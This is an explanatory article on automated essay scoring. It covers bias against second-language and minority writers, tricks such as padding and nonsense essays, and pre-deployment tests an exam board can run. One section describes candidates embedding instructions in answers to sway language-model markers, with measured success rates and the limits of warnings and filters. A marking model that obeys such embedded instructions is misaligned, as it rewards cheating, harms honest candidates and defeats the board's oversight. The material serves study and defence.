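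The engine put 78 per cent of the essays in the same band as ETS (kappa 0.70). But within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of four European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Among the essays that ETS rated high, the engine agreed on 86 per cent of those by German speakers but only 52 per cent of those by Japanese speakers.

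The mix of training essays does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number (56 and 52), yet the engine scored Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high. The gap also does not simply separate European from Asian candidates, since Hindi speakers did almost as well as French speakers.

Gayed leaves open whether the engine is biased or has picked up real differences within the three broad bands. Even a perfect marker would produce some of the gap. ETS rated 43 per cent of the European-language essays high, against 22 per cent of the East Asian ones, so a European essay in the medium band is more likely to be near the top of it than an East Asian one. Human marks also contain random error, so a medium score given to a writer from a stronger group is more often the result of harsh marking than one given to a writer from a weaker group.

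By a rough calculation, if human scores in each group follow a bell curve and have a reliability of 0.8, a perfect marker would show a gap of about 0.17 points in the medium band and 0.11 in the low band. That is around half of what Gayed found. The other half could be bias, but if the human scores were less reliable than assumed, their unreliability would explain more of the gap.

Gayed points out that in an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on marked essays also overrated German speakers (SMD +0.29). He takes this as a sign that the cause lies in the writing and not in one model. But both studies compared their models with the same human marks, so random error in those marks would shift both results in the same direction. ETS's original scores, or a second human marking of a few hundred essays, would help to settle the question.

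*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by gender or language across the main set of essays from a French certification exam. On essays where the human markers agreed only weakly, language explained up to 20 per cent of the variation in one measure of the scoring engine's errors, but such biases appeared in only one of ten trained versions.

### Race and ethnicity in American school essays

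In 2024 Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o mark 13,121 essays by American pupils on a scale of 1 to 6. The Hechinger Report describes their unpublished draft. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.8, against 3.7 from human markers. It marked White, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower than the human markers did, and Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower. Neither the model nor the human markers knew the pupils' race.

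The researchers could not explain the extra loss. One possible cause is that models tend to give few high marks. Asian Americans had the highest average human mark (4.3), and GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6, while human markers gave 732 essays that mark. A marker that moved every mark 40 per cent of the way towards the average would take an extra 0.24 points from a group whose average was 0.6 points higher. But if this were the only cause, white, Black and Hispanic pupils would also have lost different amounts, unless their average human marks were similar. Comparing pupils from different groups who had received the same human mark would test this explanation better.

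Later work with the same model found a smaller difference. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o mark about 5,200 other school essays. They gave it an example essay for each score and told it how common each score was, whereas Johnson and Zhang had shown it no marked essays. Its average scores were close to human markers' averages for every racial group, and for English learners and poorer pupils.

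Burleigh and colleagues concluded that bias was minimal, but they counted a difference as practically important only if it reached half a standard deviation. The 0.4 gap in the invented exam would not count as important by that standard, although it raised the number of second-language writers who failed from 32 to 55.

Comparisons with older software are mixed. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that a traditional scoring model differed more from human markers on English learners' essays, while language models showed "subtler disparities".

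The evidence also rests on few collections of essays. In 2024 *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* found only two public sets that recorded the writers' backgrounds. Johnson and Zhang used the larger one, PERSUADE 2.0, as did several other studies of bias, so their results are not independent. A quirk in how people marked those essays would affect them all.

### Same content, different wording

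Researchers can test for uneven marking without relying on human marks by changing only the wording of an answer and having the model mark both versions. Rudra Jadhav constructed 180 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing for *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, and added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. All three changes lowered essay marks, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations. The largest figure probably exaggerates the harm, because marks for constructed answers of similar quality have a small standard deviation.

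Mathematics answers by real pupils gave a different result. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues collected 394 answers containing features of African American English, such as "they be similar" for "they are similar". They replaced the feature in each answer with standard English and had GPT-4o mark both versions. The change made no difference to the marks. However, most of the rewritten answers still contained other non-standard features or spelling mistakes, so the experiment shows little about answers written entirely in dialect. Even a small effect would matter, because a pupil who lost 0.2 marks out of 4 on each of 25 problems would lose 5 marks out of 100.

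Whether such a loss is unfair depends on what the exam is meant to measure. An English test is meant to measure grammar, so candidates should lose some marks for grammatical errors, but a science exam is not. *NLP-Enabled Automated Assessment of Scientific Explanations* describes PyrEval, a program designed to mark the science in pupils' writing without penalising features such as a verb that does not agree with its subject. Many exams fall between the two. A history essay, for example, needs clear prose, but a mark scheme may not specify how many grammar mistakes make prose unclear.

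### When the human marks are biased

The SMD measures a machine's marks against human marks, so if the human marks are wrong, a biased machine can pass the check and a fair one can fail. Suppose that the two groups in the invented exam write equally well and deserve an average of 60, but examiners give second-language writers three marks too few. A machine that copies the examiners gives that group an average of 57 and has an SMD of zero. A machine that marks everyone correctly gives the group an average of 60 and has an SMD of +0.3, which wrongly suggests that it favours them.

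An exam board can rarely tell from real data which of these situations it is in. In the study by Burleigh and colleagues, GPT-4o marked Black pupils 0.71 standard deviations lower than Asian pupils. The human markers had also given Black pupils lower marks, despite training against bias. The gap may reflect unequal schooling, in which case a marker that removed it would misreport how well pupils write. It may also reflect bias that the human markers and the model share. Comparing the two sets of marks can't separate these explanations.

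Experiments that change only the wording work better, because they compare the model's marks for different versions of the same answer. But they cover only the features the researchers thought to change, and a candidate's background also affects their choice of examples and the order of their argument.

### A marker that cannot see names

Supporters of automated marking can reply that a program can mark an essay without any information about who wrote it. The candidate's name, face or reputation then can't affect the mark, as it could with a teacher who knows the candidate.

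Siedahmed and colleagues cite experiments in which people penalised African American grammar more heavily than poor writing, and GPT-4 was slightly less biased than those people. Badola, Zhang and Li report in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that language models also struggled to predict a writer's race from essays.

A candidate's first language can be hard to hide from a language model. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had GPT-4o guess the backgrounds of 5,592 pupils from their essays. It gave a guess for gender in only 8 per cent of cases, but it guessed whether English was the writer's first language in 99 per cent and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Answering "native" every time would have been more accurate, because 90 per cent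 of the pupils were native speakers. On the one essay topic with many non-native writers, though, GPT-4o was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "native".

Yang and colleagues also had the model mark the essays in separate sessions. Among pupils whose background it had guessed correctly, its marking errors were about 0.2 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones, on a six-point scale. Among the other pupils, the two groups differed very little. This doesn't prove that recognising a non-native writer caused the larger errors, because an essay full of unusual phrasing is both easier to recognise as non-native and harder to mark.

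A model can disadvantage a group without identifying it. The TOEFL engine received only the topic and the essay, and AI-text detectors have wrongly flagged non-native writers based on wording alone. Many exam boards already have human examiners mark without names, so hiding names gives a program no advantage over them. The fair comparison is between a program and an examiner who both see only the script.

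Hiding candidates' personal details from a marking model is sensible. JBHE's *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism* describes an experiment in which four models commented on 600 essays by middle school pupils, first without information about the writer and then with details such as race, gender or a learning disability. The models gave more praise when told that a pupil was Black, and focused more on correcting the English when told that a pupil was Hispanic. Tan and Phalen, who appear to be two of the researchers, told Fox News that some feedback for pupils labelled as disabled had too much praise and less substantial criticism. The experiment looked at comments, so it doesn't show whether marks would also have changed. A school that pastes a pupil's support plan into a marking tool would take that risk for little benefit.

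### Proposed corrections

The simplest proposal is to tell the model to ignore style, but in Jadhav's experiment the bias persisted despite such an instruction. In the essay experiments that Siedahmed and colleagues cite, describing the features of African American English and asking the model to treat the essay as written in the pupil's own voice reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Naming a dialect can also make the bias worse, as it did in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), where models judged people from their tweets. An exam board would have to test its own wording on its own exam.

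Another approach is to measure the model's strictness and correct for it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that models often marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did, and that a very small set of human-marked essays was often enough to detect this. Harshness or leniency on content and organisation typically took many more essays to detect. The board could then correct for harshness by adding the same number of marks to every essay, without knowing any candidate's background, but this would not close a gap between groups caused by phrasing.

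Developers of trained scoring engines can add more essays from under-represented groups to the training data. Badola and colleagues had language models write essays meant to represent these groups and found that adding them could reduce bias. But models struggled to tell which group an essay was meant to represent, so the benefit may not come from capturing how a group writes.

Finally, a board could correct each group's marks directly. In the invented exam, it would take one mark from each first-language writer and give four to each second-language writer. If the 1,000 candidates were competing for 160 university places, first-language writers would get 144 and second-language writers 16 on the uncorrected machine marks, compared with 128 and 32 after the correction. If the machine was wrong, the correction gives 16 second-language writers places they deserved, but if it was right and the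 human marks were too generous to second-language writers, 16 first-language writers lose places they had earned.

Even when a correction is right on average, it is wrong for many individuals. If every second-language writer were given four extra marks, one whose English is indistinguishable from a native speaker's would gain four marks but may have lost none through machine marking, while one who had lost eight because of their phrasing would get back only half of them.

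## Answers that sway the marker without being better

Second-language writers can lose marks through phrasing they never meant the marker to notice. Other candidates change their answers to raise the mark, and some of these changes work without improving the answer.

These answers work because programs that predict marks often rely on stand-ins for quality. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, traces this practice to Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s. A computer could not judge how aptly a student chose words, so Page proposed counting uncommon words instead. Perelman compares this to judging how much people have read by the books in their house. Someone with three walls of books has probably read a lot, but may have bought them for show.

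An engine may also use length as a stand-in for quality. Suppose that in its training essays, every extra 100 words is associated with an extra half mark, because good writers write more in the time allowed. If the engine scores new essays at that rate, a candidate who repeats 200 words gains a whole mark.

Generative marking has no such formula, but the experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that small models do not judge vocabulary separately from grammar, so ornate words might raise other marks as well as the one for vocabulary.

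### Padding, long words and nonsense

In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. One essay began, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." It got 6 out of 6 from e-rater, the trained scoring engine that ETS uses for the GRE.

Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a paid practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. According to Perelman, e-rater judged organisation and development by counting the parts of an essay and measuring their average length.

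ETS responded with a filter. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that it separated the nonsense from genuine essays without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real submissions, and human markers had already given those 76 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score. In high-stakes tests, a person usually reviews a flagged essay. Even without the filter, a human marker would have read a nonsense essay in the real GRE, because e-rater gives only one of the two scores, as Perelman acknowledges on his web page *BABEL Generator*.

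Perelman replied that the filter solves a problem that does not exist, since nobody can run his program in an exam hall. His concern is that students can learn the same tricks and use them in essays that make some sense. The evidence that these tricks work is stronger for length than for long words. Cahill and colleagues summarise a 2001 study in which repeating the same paragraphs was enough to fool the e-rater of the time. In another, from 2014, replacing up to 5 per cent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90 per cent of scores unchanged. Perelman objects that 5 per cent is very little. But *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), which tested neural scoring engines, also found no evidence that complex words alone raised scores.

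A newer system resisted most of these tricks. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) examined its marking of a situational judgment test, in which students read or watch a scenario, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and write what they would do. The system is a trained scoring engine that uses language models from the GPT-5 family to detect signs of skills such as collaboration, then weights the results with a formula fitted to human marks. The researchers altered 545 real answers to 30 questions and had the system mark them again.

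| Change to the answers | Average mark (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Added sentence naming the skill tested | 3.09 |
| Added summary of the scenario | 3.12 |
| Added stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered | 2.98 |
| 50% of characters altered | 1.70 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

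Summarising the scenario made the answers 77 per cent longer but did not raise the mark. Repeating the whole answer lowered the mark, whereas in an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi it had raised a neural engine's marks by 0.93 on a six-point scale. The spelling result is also impressive, because text with 30 per cent of its characters altered is barely legible.

The stock sentence was the only trick that worked, adding 0.17 marks on average. The spread of the marks also shrank, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. The researchers tried only one such sentence, far fewer than a coaching school would try.

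These results may not carry over to an essay exam. The answers averaged 54 words, which left little room for padding, and the designers built the system to ignore writing quality. Most essay exams test style and organisation, among other things, so an essay marker has to take writing quality into account. The test was also mainly low-stakes, and both researchers work for the company that runs it.

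General-purpose models differ in how they treat padding, so an exam board would have to test the model it uses. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had five models choose between two responses. Three tended to prefer a response with added filler, while Claude tended to prefer the shorter one.

When a marker rewards length, fast writers and coached candidates gain, and concise writers lose. Perelman reports that several early engines gave Lincoln's 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s. A marker that penalises repetition can also hurt honest candidates. Someone who accidentally pasted an answer twice would probably lose a fraction of a mark under Walsh and Ivan's system, although an examiner might ignore the second copy.

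Unusual wording may also make marking less accurate. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, had a program replace words in science answers with synonyms. This reduced the accuracy of a Qwen model's marking more than typing errors did. But some replacements changed the meaning of the answers, so some of the model's rejections were correct.

### Instructions inside an answer

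An embedded instruction is a message to the marking model that a candidate writes in an answer to change the model's behaviour. Such instructions do not work on e-rater, which only measures the text. A language model, however, receives the answer and the board's instructions as one text. The software can label where the answer begins and ends, but the labels are also part of that text. Since developers train models to follow instructions, the model may treat a request in the answer as if it came from the board.

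The most detailed measurements come from Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*. They took 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions, added three types of embedded instruction, and had five models mark them. They assumed that the candidate had never seen the questions or the mark scheme. On average, 56.9 per cent of the attempts raised the mark. This figure counts any rise, however small, and a few of the rises may have been ordinary variation between runs. The attempts worked least often on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where two of the three types succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time.

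Older and smaller experiments also show that an answer can manipulate the model marking it. Karjus and colleagues added an embedded instruction to 100 of the Estonian grade 9 essays and gave GPT-4.1 no protection against it. Every essay gained between 2 and 16 marks out of 27, with an average gain of 6.43. *How to Trick Your AI TA* (2025) reports success rates of up to about 97 per cent for attacks on models that mark program code.

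Deng and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their Qwen model rejected over 90 per cent of manipulative inputs. But they replaced the student's answer with the manipulative text instead of adding to it, so the model had nothing it could plausibly give marks for. A real candidate would be more likely to write an answer as well.

Li and colleagues also tested two defences, a warning in the marking instructions and a filter (a separate model that screens each answer before marking). The table shows their results against the type of instruction that was hardest to stop, with the average gain given as a share of the marks available.

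| Marker | Marks raised despite warning | Marks raised despite filter | Average gain with warning | Average gain with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 73% | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 23% | 21% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 17% | 40% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 18% | 30% | 5% |

The warning is easy to add and changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1 per cent. Its position seems to matter. In the one small model the researchers examined closely, a warning before the answer weakened the influence of the embedded text more than one after it.

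The filter worked much better, but the table overstates its benefit because the researchers assumed that every answer it caught would get exactly the mark it deserved. In practice, somebody has to remove the offending text or mark the answer by hand. Filters also work best against familiar attacks. A second filter caught 96 per cent of the most common type of embedded instruction but only 3 per cent of the hardest type.

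Candidates who get away with embedding an instruction in an answer gain at the expense of everyone they compete with for places. Defences against this can also hurt honest candidates. The figures for the better filter imply that it flagged about 0.4 per cent of ordinary answers. If 100 of 100,000 answers contained an embedded instruction, the filter would catch between 78 and 94 of them, depending on the type, and would also flag about 400 ordinary ones. More than four-fifths of the flags would be wrong because so few answers contain an instruction. AI-text detectors have the same problem when few candidates cheat.

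An honest answer may also contain an instruction for a good reason. An English exam might ask for a note telling a babysitter what to do, and a computing exam might ask how attacks on language models work. Karjus and colleagues point out that such text can influence a model even if the writer did not intend it. A board that automatically gave zero to flagged answers would punish these candidates, so an examiner should read the answer before anyone acts on the flag.

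### Prose that resembles the model's own

Candidates who hand in AI-written work may get an extra advantage if a language model marks it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models tended to rate GPT's essays above human ones, possibly because GPT's writing is more predictable. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites evidence that models give higher ratings to predictable (low-perplexity) text, which some detectors use as a sign of AI writing. A smooth, conventional essay could therefore get a higher mark and also lead to an accusation of cheating.

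Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the grade 12 exam and then mark them in separate sessions. It gave 19 essays the full 27 marks and one essay 26, compared with an average of 18.2 for the pupils' essays. But no person marked the 20 essays, and GPT-4.1 had written them with guidance based on the mark scheme, so they may simply have been very good.

Other research also has difficulty separating preference from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. The unjustified preference persisted mainly where the model was bad at the task. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference to the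 evaluators' uncertainty. This weakened the evidence for a bias but did not eliminate it.

The candidate's choice of model may not matter much. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models liked one another's writing and had no detectable extra preference for their own.

Yeadon and colleagues found the opposite at Durham, where models gave AI-written physics essays lower marks than students' essays in nearly all conditions. Human markers gave the students' and AI essays almost the same average, 66.2 and 66.4, but they barely agreed on which scripts were better, so their averages are weak evidence that the two groups were equally good. Still, the result is hard to explain if models always favour machine prose. Walsh and Ivan also found little sign of such a preference when they had GPT-5 mini rewrite students' answers at six reading levels. Only the most difficult version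 scored higher than the students' own wording, by 0.11 marks.

A trained scoring engine can overrate AI-written essays without any preference for AI writing. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), several models each wrote 200 GRE essays. Experienced GRE markers, who did not know that any of the essays came from AI, gave them averages between 4 and 5 out of 6. In *AI-assisted Writing*, published by ETS, Hao (2026) reports that the e-rater scoring engine gave the AI-written essays higher scores than the human markers did.

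Hao's explanation is that e-rater was trained on essays by people, and people who write grammatically and organise their essays clearly usually reason well too. Suppose that examiners average a mark for language and a mark for reasoning, and that most students get similar marks for both. An engine that measures only language will then give most students about the same mark as the examiners do. But if an AI-written essay deserves 6 for language and 3 for reasoning, the examiners will give it 4.5 and the engine will give it 6.

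Hao denies that this makes e-rater flawed and says that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. This is generous, since e-rater gives marks for reasoning it cannot assess, but he is right that the weakness mattered less when students had to write every sentence themselves. He recommends screening for AI-written essays where the rules forbid them and giving more weight to evidence and argument. He notes that the problem mainly concerns unsupervised writing.

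In a supervised exam, the candidates who gain are those who naturally write polished, conventional prose. Those with good ideas and rough English lose.

Human readers may have the opposite bias. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), university admissions staff gave markedly lower scores to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. The detector GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays they suspected. Either the staff or the detector was wrong about those essays, and some honest applicants probably lost marks because their writing resembled AI's.

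### What candidates learn to write

Perelman expects machine marking to push schools towards memorised word lists and inflated prose, because "what is tested becomes what is taught." Some evidence from the GRE fits this prediction. E-rater scored issue essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human markers did on the six-point scale, and ETS researchers suggested that this might be because coaching schools have students memorise long passages.

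Students wrote to a formula long before machines marked their work. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. Those readers could recognise the formula and discount it, but a marking program does so only if its developers have anticipated the trick.

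Even a trick that gains little can damage an exam when everyone uses it. If every student in Walsh and Ivan's test had added the stock sentence, none would have gained an advantage over a typical rival. But the standard deviation of the marks would have fallen from 1.17 to 1.02, leaving less difference between the marks of strong and weak students. Students would also have spent time learning the sentence rather than how to handle a quarrel.

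Language models make it easier to find such tricks, because a student can have a model mark practice essays repeatedly and keep whatever raises the score. The student may learn to write well this way if the model's marks reflect good writing. Karjus and colleagues point out that their public mark scheme describes qualities of a finished text that a model can reliably produce. They suggest adding an oral exam or a short marked task in which candidates explain their argument or their use of sources. Both would make memorised prose less useful, but an oral exam would take up much of the examiner time that machine marking was meant to save.

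## What tests before use can and cannot find

An exam board can look for most of these weaknesses before any candidate's result depends on the software. Eight tests are worth running, and the cheapest should come first, because a fault they reveal would spoil the results of the others. For example, if the software cuts off long answers before they reach the language model, the model will disagree with examiners however well it marks. The board should also decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results, because once it has paid for a system, it will be tempted to accept whatever figures it gets.

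### Answers with known marks

The first test uses a few hundred invented answers whose correct marks the board has already set. Staff type them in on the devices that candidates use and track the results through to the certificate. The answers should cover every type of question, the longest response allowed, blanks and accented letters, and should produce totals just above and below each grade boundary. The system passes only if every mark, total and grade is correct.

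A language model can give the same answer different marks, which makes an exact comparison difficult. The board can temporarily replace the model with a simple program that returns a fixed mark for each answer. Any wrong result must then come from the surrounding software. This test could have revealed the misordered keys in IELTS if the invented answers had included answers to gap-filling questions.

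The stand-in program should also return some faulty output. In her paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson cites ETS researchers who found that a generative marker may return a punctuation character instead of a mark. The software that receives this output must report a problem and not record a 0.

Staff can then put the real model back and check that it uses the whole answer. Ofqual requires marking to take account of all the evidence that candidates are allowed to submit. Joanna Williamson points out that without a specific check, nobody could tell whether a system had marked only the first half of an answer. One way is to collect answers that earn a mark in their last sentence and have the model mark each one with and without that sentence. The mark should fall when the sentence is missing.

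ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) advises running a full test plan before an exam and again after any part of the system changes.

### Comparison with examiners

The second test uses real scripts that two examiners have marked independently. The board needs both marks to see how far examiners differ from each other before it can judge the gap between the model and an examiner. According to ETS, these scripts should represent the candidates who will take the exam and be separate from those that developers used to build the system. In generative marking, this separation also rules out scripts that staff used to write or choose the instructions.

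The usual pass conditions come from three ETS researchers. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed them in 2012. (This is David Williamson, not the author of the Ofqual paper.)

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Agreement between system and examiner | Kappa or correlation of at least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with agreement between two examiners | Less than 0.10 |
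| Standardised mean difference | Less than 0.15 in either direction |

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain the reasoning behind 0.70. Squaring it gives 0.49, so the system accounts for about half of the variation in the marks, and the rest is error. All three figures are widely used rules of thumb. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, for instance, lists kappa and the standardised mean difference among its measures.

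These limits allow a lot of error. If marks have a standard deviation of 10, a system that correlates with an examiner at 0.70 will typically differ from that examiner by 7.7 marks, although some of that difference is the examiner's own error. A system with a mean difference just under 0.15 standard deviations could mark everyone about 1.5 marks too low. If the pass mark is one standard deviation below the average, 198 in every 1,000 candidates would then fail instead of 159.

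Williamson and colleagues meant their guidelines for software that marks alongside a person, and suggested that a system marking alone might need stricter ones. ETS says there is generally no single acceptable threshold, because the right one depends on the exam and on how people use the results. It also depends on how much a question counts. In the English test that Casabianca and colleagues studied, one writing question was worth 2 of the 43 marks, so an error there would do much less harm than in an exam that consists of one essay.

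A fixed threshold also causes difficulty when examiners disagree with one another. Uto (2026) derives two ceilings for kappa from the reliability of the human marks. One is the highest value that a perfect marker could reach, and the other is the value for a marker with the same amount of error as a person. If the reliability of a single examiner's marks is r, the formula for kappa gives

perfect marker: 2r ÷ (1 + r)

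marker as good as an examiner: r

If examiners' marks have a reliability of 0.6, a perfect marker would score 0.75 for agreement with an examiner, and a marker only as good as an examiner would score 0.60. The second would fail a test that requires 0.70, even though it marked as well as the person it was meant to replace.

To show how to weigh such figures, ETS invents a school social studies test that has five short questions, each with its own trained scoring engine.

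| Question | Kappa between examiners | Kappa between engine and examiner | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.148 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.112 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.109 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.013 |

Only question 5 meets all three thresholds, but ETS has no major concerns about questions 2 and 3 because the engine agreed with examiners slightly better than the examiners agreed with each other. That standard is reasonable for a low-stakes test. In an exam that decides university places, a kappa of 0.55 between examiners would suggest that the question or its mark scheme is too vague, and the board should fix that before automating the marking.

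### Why good agreement is not enough

According to both Joanna Williamson's paper and the ETS guidance, agreement with examiners is not enough on its own. One reason is that two measures can agree closely without measuring the same thing. ETS gives the example of reading and mathematics scores, which are often highly correlated. A system could likewise agree with examiners because it rewards something that usually accompanies good work. Agreement alone is evidence that a system predicts examiners' marks, but not that it applies the mark scheme or improves on human marking.

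A model's errors may also differ in kind from an examiner's. If a board assigns scripts to examiners at random, differences between two examiners can be linked to the type of candidate only by chance, whereas differences between a model and an examiner can be linked to it systematically. A kappa of 0.75 between a model and examiners could therefore hide more unfairness than the same kappa between two examiners.

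Agreement statistics can even miss poor accuracy. Casabianca and colleagues recommend another measure, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares the system's marks with the true mark, meaning the average that many trained examiners would give the answer:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between system marks and true marks) ÷ (variance of true marks)

A PRMSE of 1 means that the system predicts true marks perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving everyone the average mark. Nobody can observe true marks, but a board can estimate the PRMSE if two examiners have marked some of the scripts. Suppose the average squared difference between the system and an examiner is 3, and the board estimates from the pairs of human marks that 2 of this is the examiner's random error. The remaining 1 is the system's error. If true marks have a variance of 4,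 the PRMSE is 1 − 1 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

Casabianca and colleagues found a question with a kappa of 0.86 and a mean difference of 0.01 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. A board that looked only at the first two figures would have accepted a system that predicted true marks badly.

All these measures rely on human marks, so the evidence for the machine's marks is usually no stronger than the evidence for the examiners' marks. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* adds that agreement statistics cannot establish how much inaccuracy the marks contain, or what type. A board should therefore collect other evidence. Subject experts can read scripts at every mark level, and statisticians can check whether the marks relate as expected to the same candidates' results in other parts of the exam.

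### The same comparison for each group

The third test repeats the comparison for each relevant group, such as speakers of a particular first language or candidates with a disability. It needs the double-marked scripts and information about who wrote them. The system passes if each group's mean difference is within the limit and candidates of equal ability get equal marks whatever their group. Joanna Williamson describes how Johnson and Zhang of ETS checked the second condition by adjusting for the true score.

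A system can pass the overall test and fail when its scores are compared by group. The TOEFL engine that Gayed tested had a kappa of 0.702, just above the threshold, but it scored East Asian candidates lower than European ones within the same band. Gayed also reports that in the earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, the model met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers, one of four language groups. The problem also extends beyond research systems. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) investigated notable gaps for certain demographic groups on the GRE, which uses a long-established trained scoring engine.

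Small groups make this test unreliable. If the system's marks and the examiners' marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.8, the margin of error for a group's standardised mean difference is about 1.24 ÷ √n, where n is the number of candidates. That is 0.04 for 1,000 candidates and 0.12 for 100, so with 100 candidates the real difference could be more than 0.10 even if the measured difference is zero. In Liu, Qi and Lu's study, some combinations of language and ability had as few as four essays.

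A board can collect extra scripts from small groups, as long as it allows for this when calculating the overall figures. In the ETS example, staff looked more closely at two group differences above 0.10. They accepted one of 0.12 because the group was small and nothing in the question seemed unfair. The other was 0.145 in a large group, and the question's wording was a potential problem, so they left the question out of the scores.

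For some groups, such as candidates who dictate their answers because of a rare condition, no board will find enough real scripts for a test. A board can still have someone reword ordinary answers as these candidates might phrase them, and compare the marks for the two versions.

### The same answers, repeated or altered

For the fourth test, the board has the system mark several hundred scripts ten times each, over several days and at busy and quiet hours. Most of the scripts should be near the pass mark, where variation does the most harm. The board might require that no more than 1 per cent of them pass on some runs and fail on others. The test finds marks that depend on chance or on how busy the servers are.

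The board should have the same unaltered answers marked more than once before it tests altered ones, because it needs to know how much marks move when nothing has changed. In Walsh and Ivan's spelling experiment, altering 5 per cent of the characters lowered the average mark from 3.11 to 3.06, but altering 10 per cent raised it to 3.21. The additional errors are unlikely to have improved the answers, so the rise was probably chance. A board that makes 20 such comparisons should expect about one to look statistically significant even if none of the changes has any effect.

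In the fifth test, staff change real answers in ways that should not affect the mark, such as repeating a paragraph, changing the layout, or adding spelling mistakes where the mark scheme ignores spelling. The average mark should stay the same. Because gains and losses can cancel out in the average, staff also check that individual marks move no more than they did in repeated marking.

Walsh and Ivan found in simulations that such a test needs at least 500 answers to measure the effect of a change to within about 0.1 standard deviations. They selected up to two answers to each question from each of ten mark ranges, so that strong and weak work were both well represented.

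The board also has to test changes to answers that should lower the mark, such as shuffling the words or moving an answer to a different question. Otherwise a system that gave every answer the same mark would pass the test. Joanna Williamson cites a study by Lottridge and colleagues in which engines built on BERT were more likely than an older design to overrate shuffled text, off-topic essays and nonsense in complex language.

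The sixth test uses adversarial answers, which are written to get marks they do not deserve. They might contain embedded instructions to the model, padding or memorised passages. None of these should raise the mark by more than ordinary variation. The test also needs honest answers that look suspicious, such as a note giving instructions to a babysitter, and the system should flag few enough of them for examiners to read every flagged answer. The people who write the attacks should not be the ones who built the defences, because a filter can stop a familiar kind of embedded instruction and miss nearly all of another kind. Even then, a pass shows only that the system resisted these attacks.

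### Exam-day load and a shadow run

The seventh test checks whether the system can mark the whole exam in time. If 100,000 candidates write 20 answers each and the board wants the marks within five days, the system has to process two million answers, or 4.6 every second, day and night. Staff send old or invented answers at that rate through the same service the board will use for the exam, with the known answers mixed in. Every answer must come back on time with exactly one mark, and the known answers must get the same marks as before, apart from the variation the board measured in repeated marking.

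A load test of the marking system finds answers that get lost, marked twice or delayed when the system is busy. The platform on which candidates take the exam needs a load test too, as the crashes in the California bar exam showed. But an exam board that uses a commercial service cannot control how many other customers send requests in the same week.

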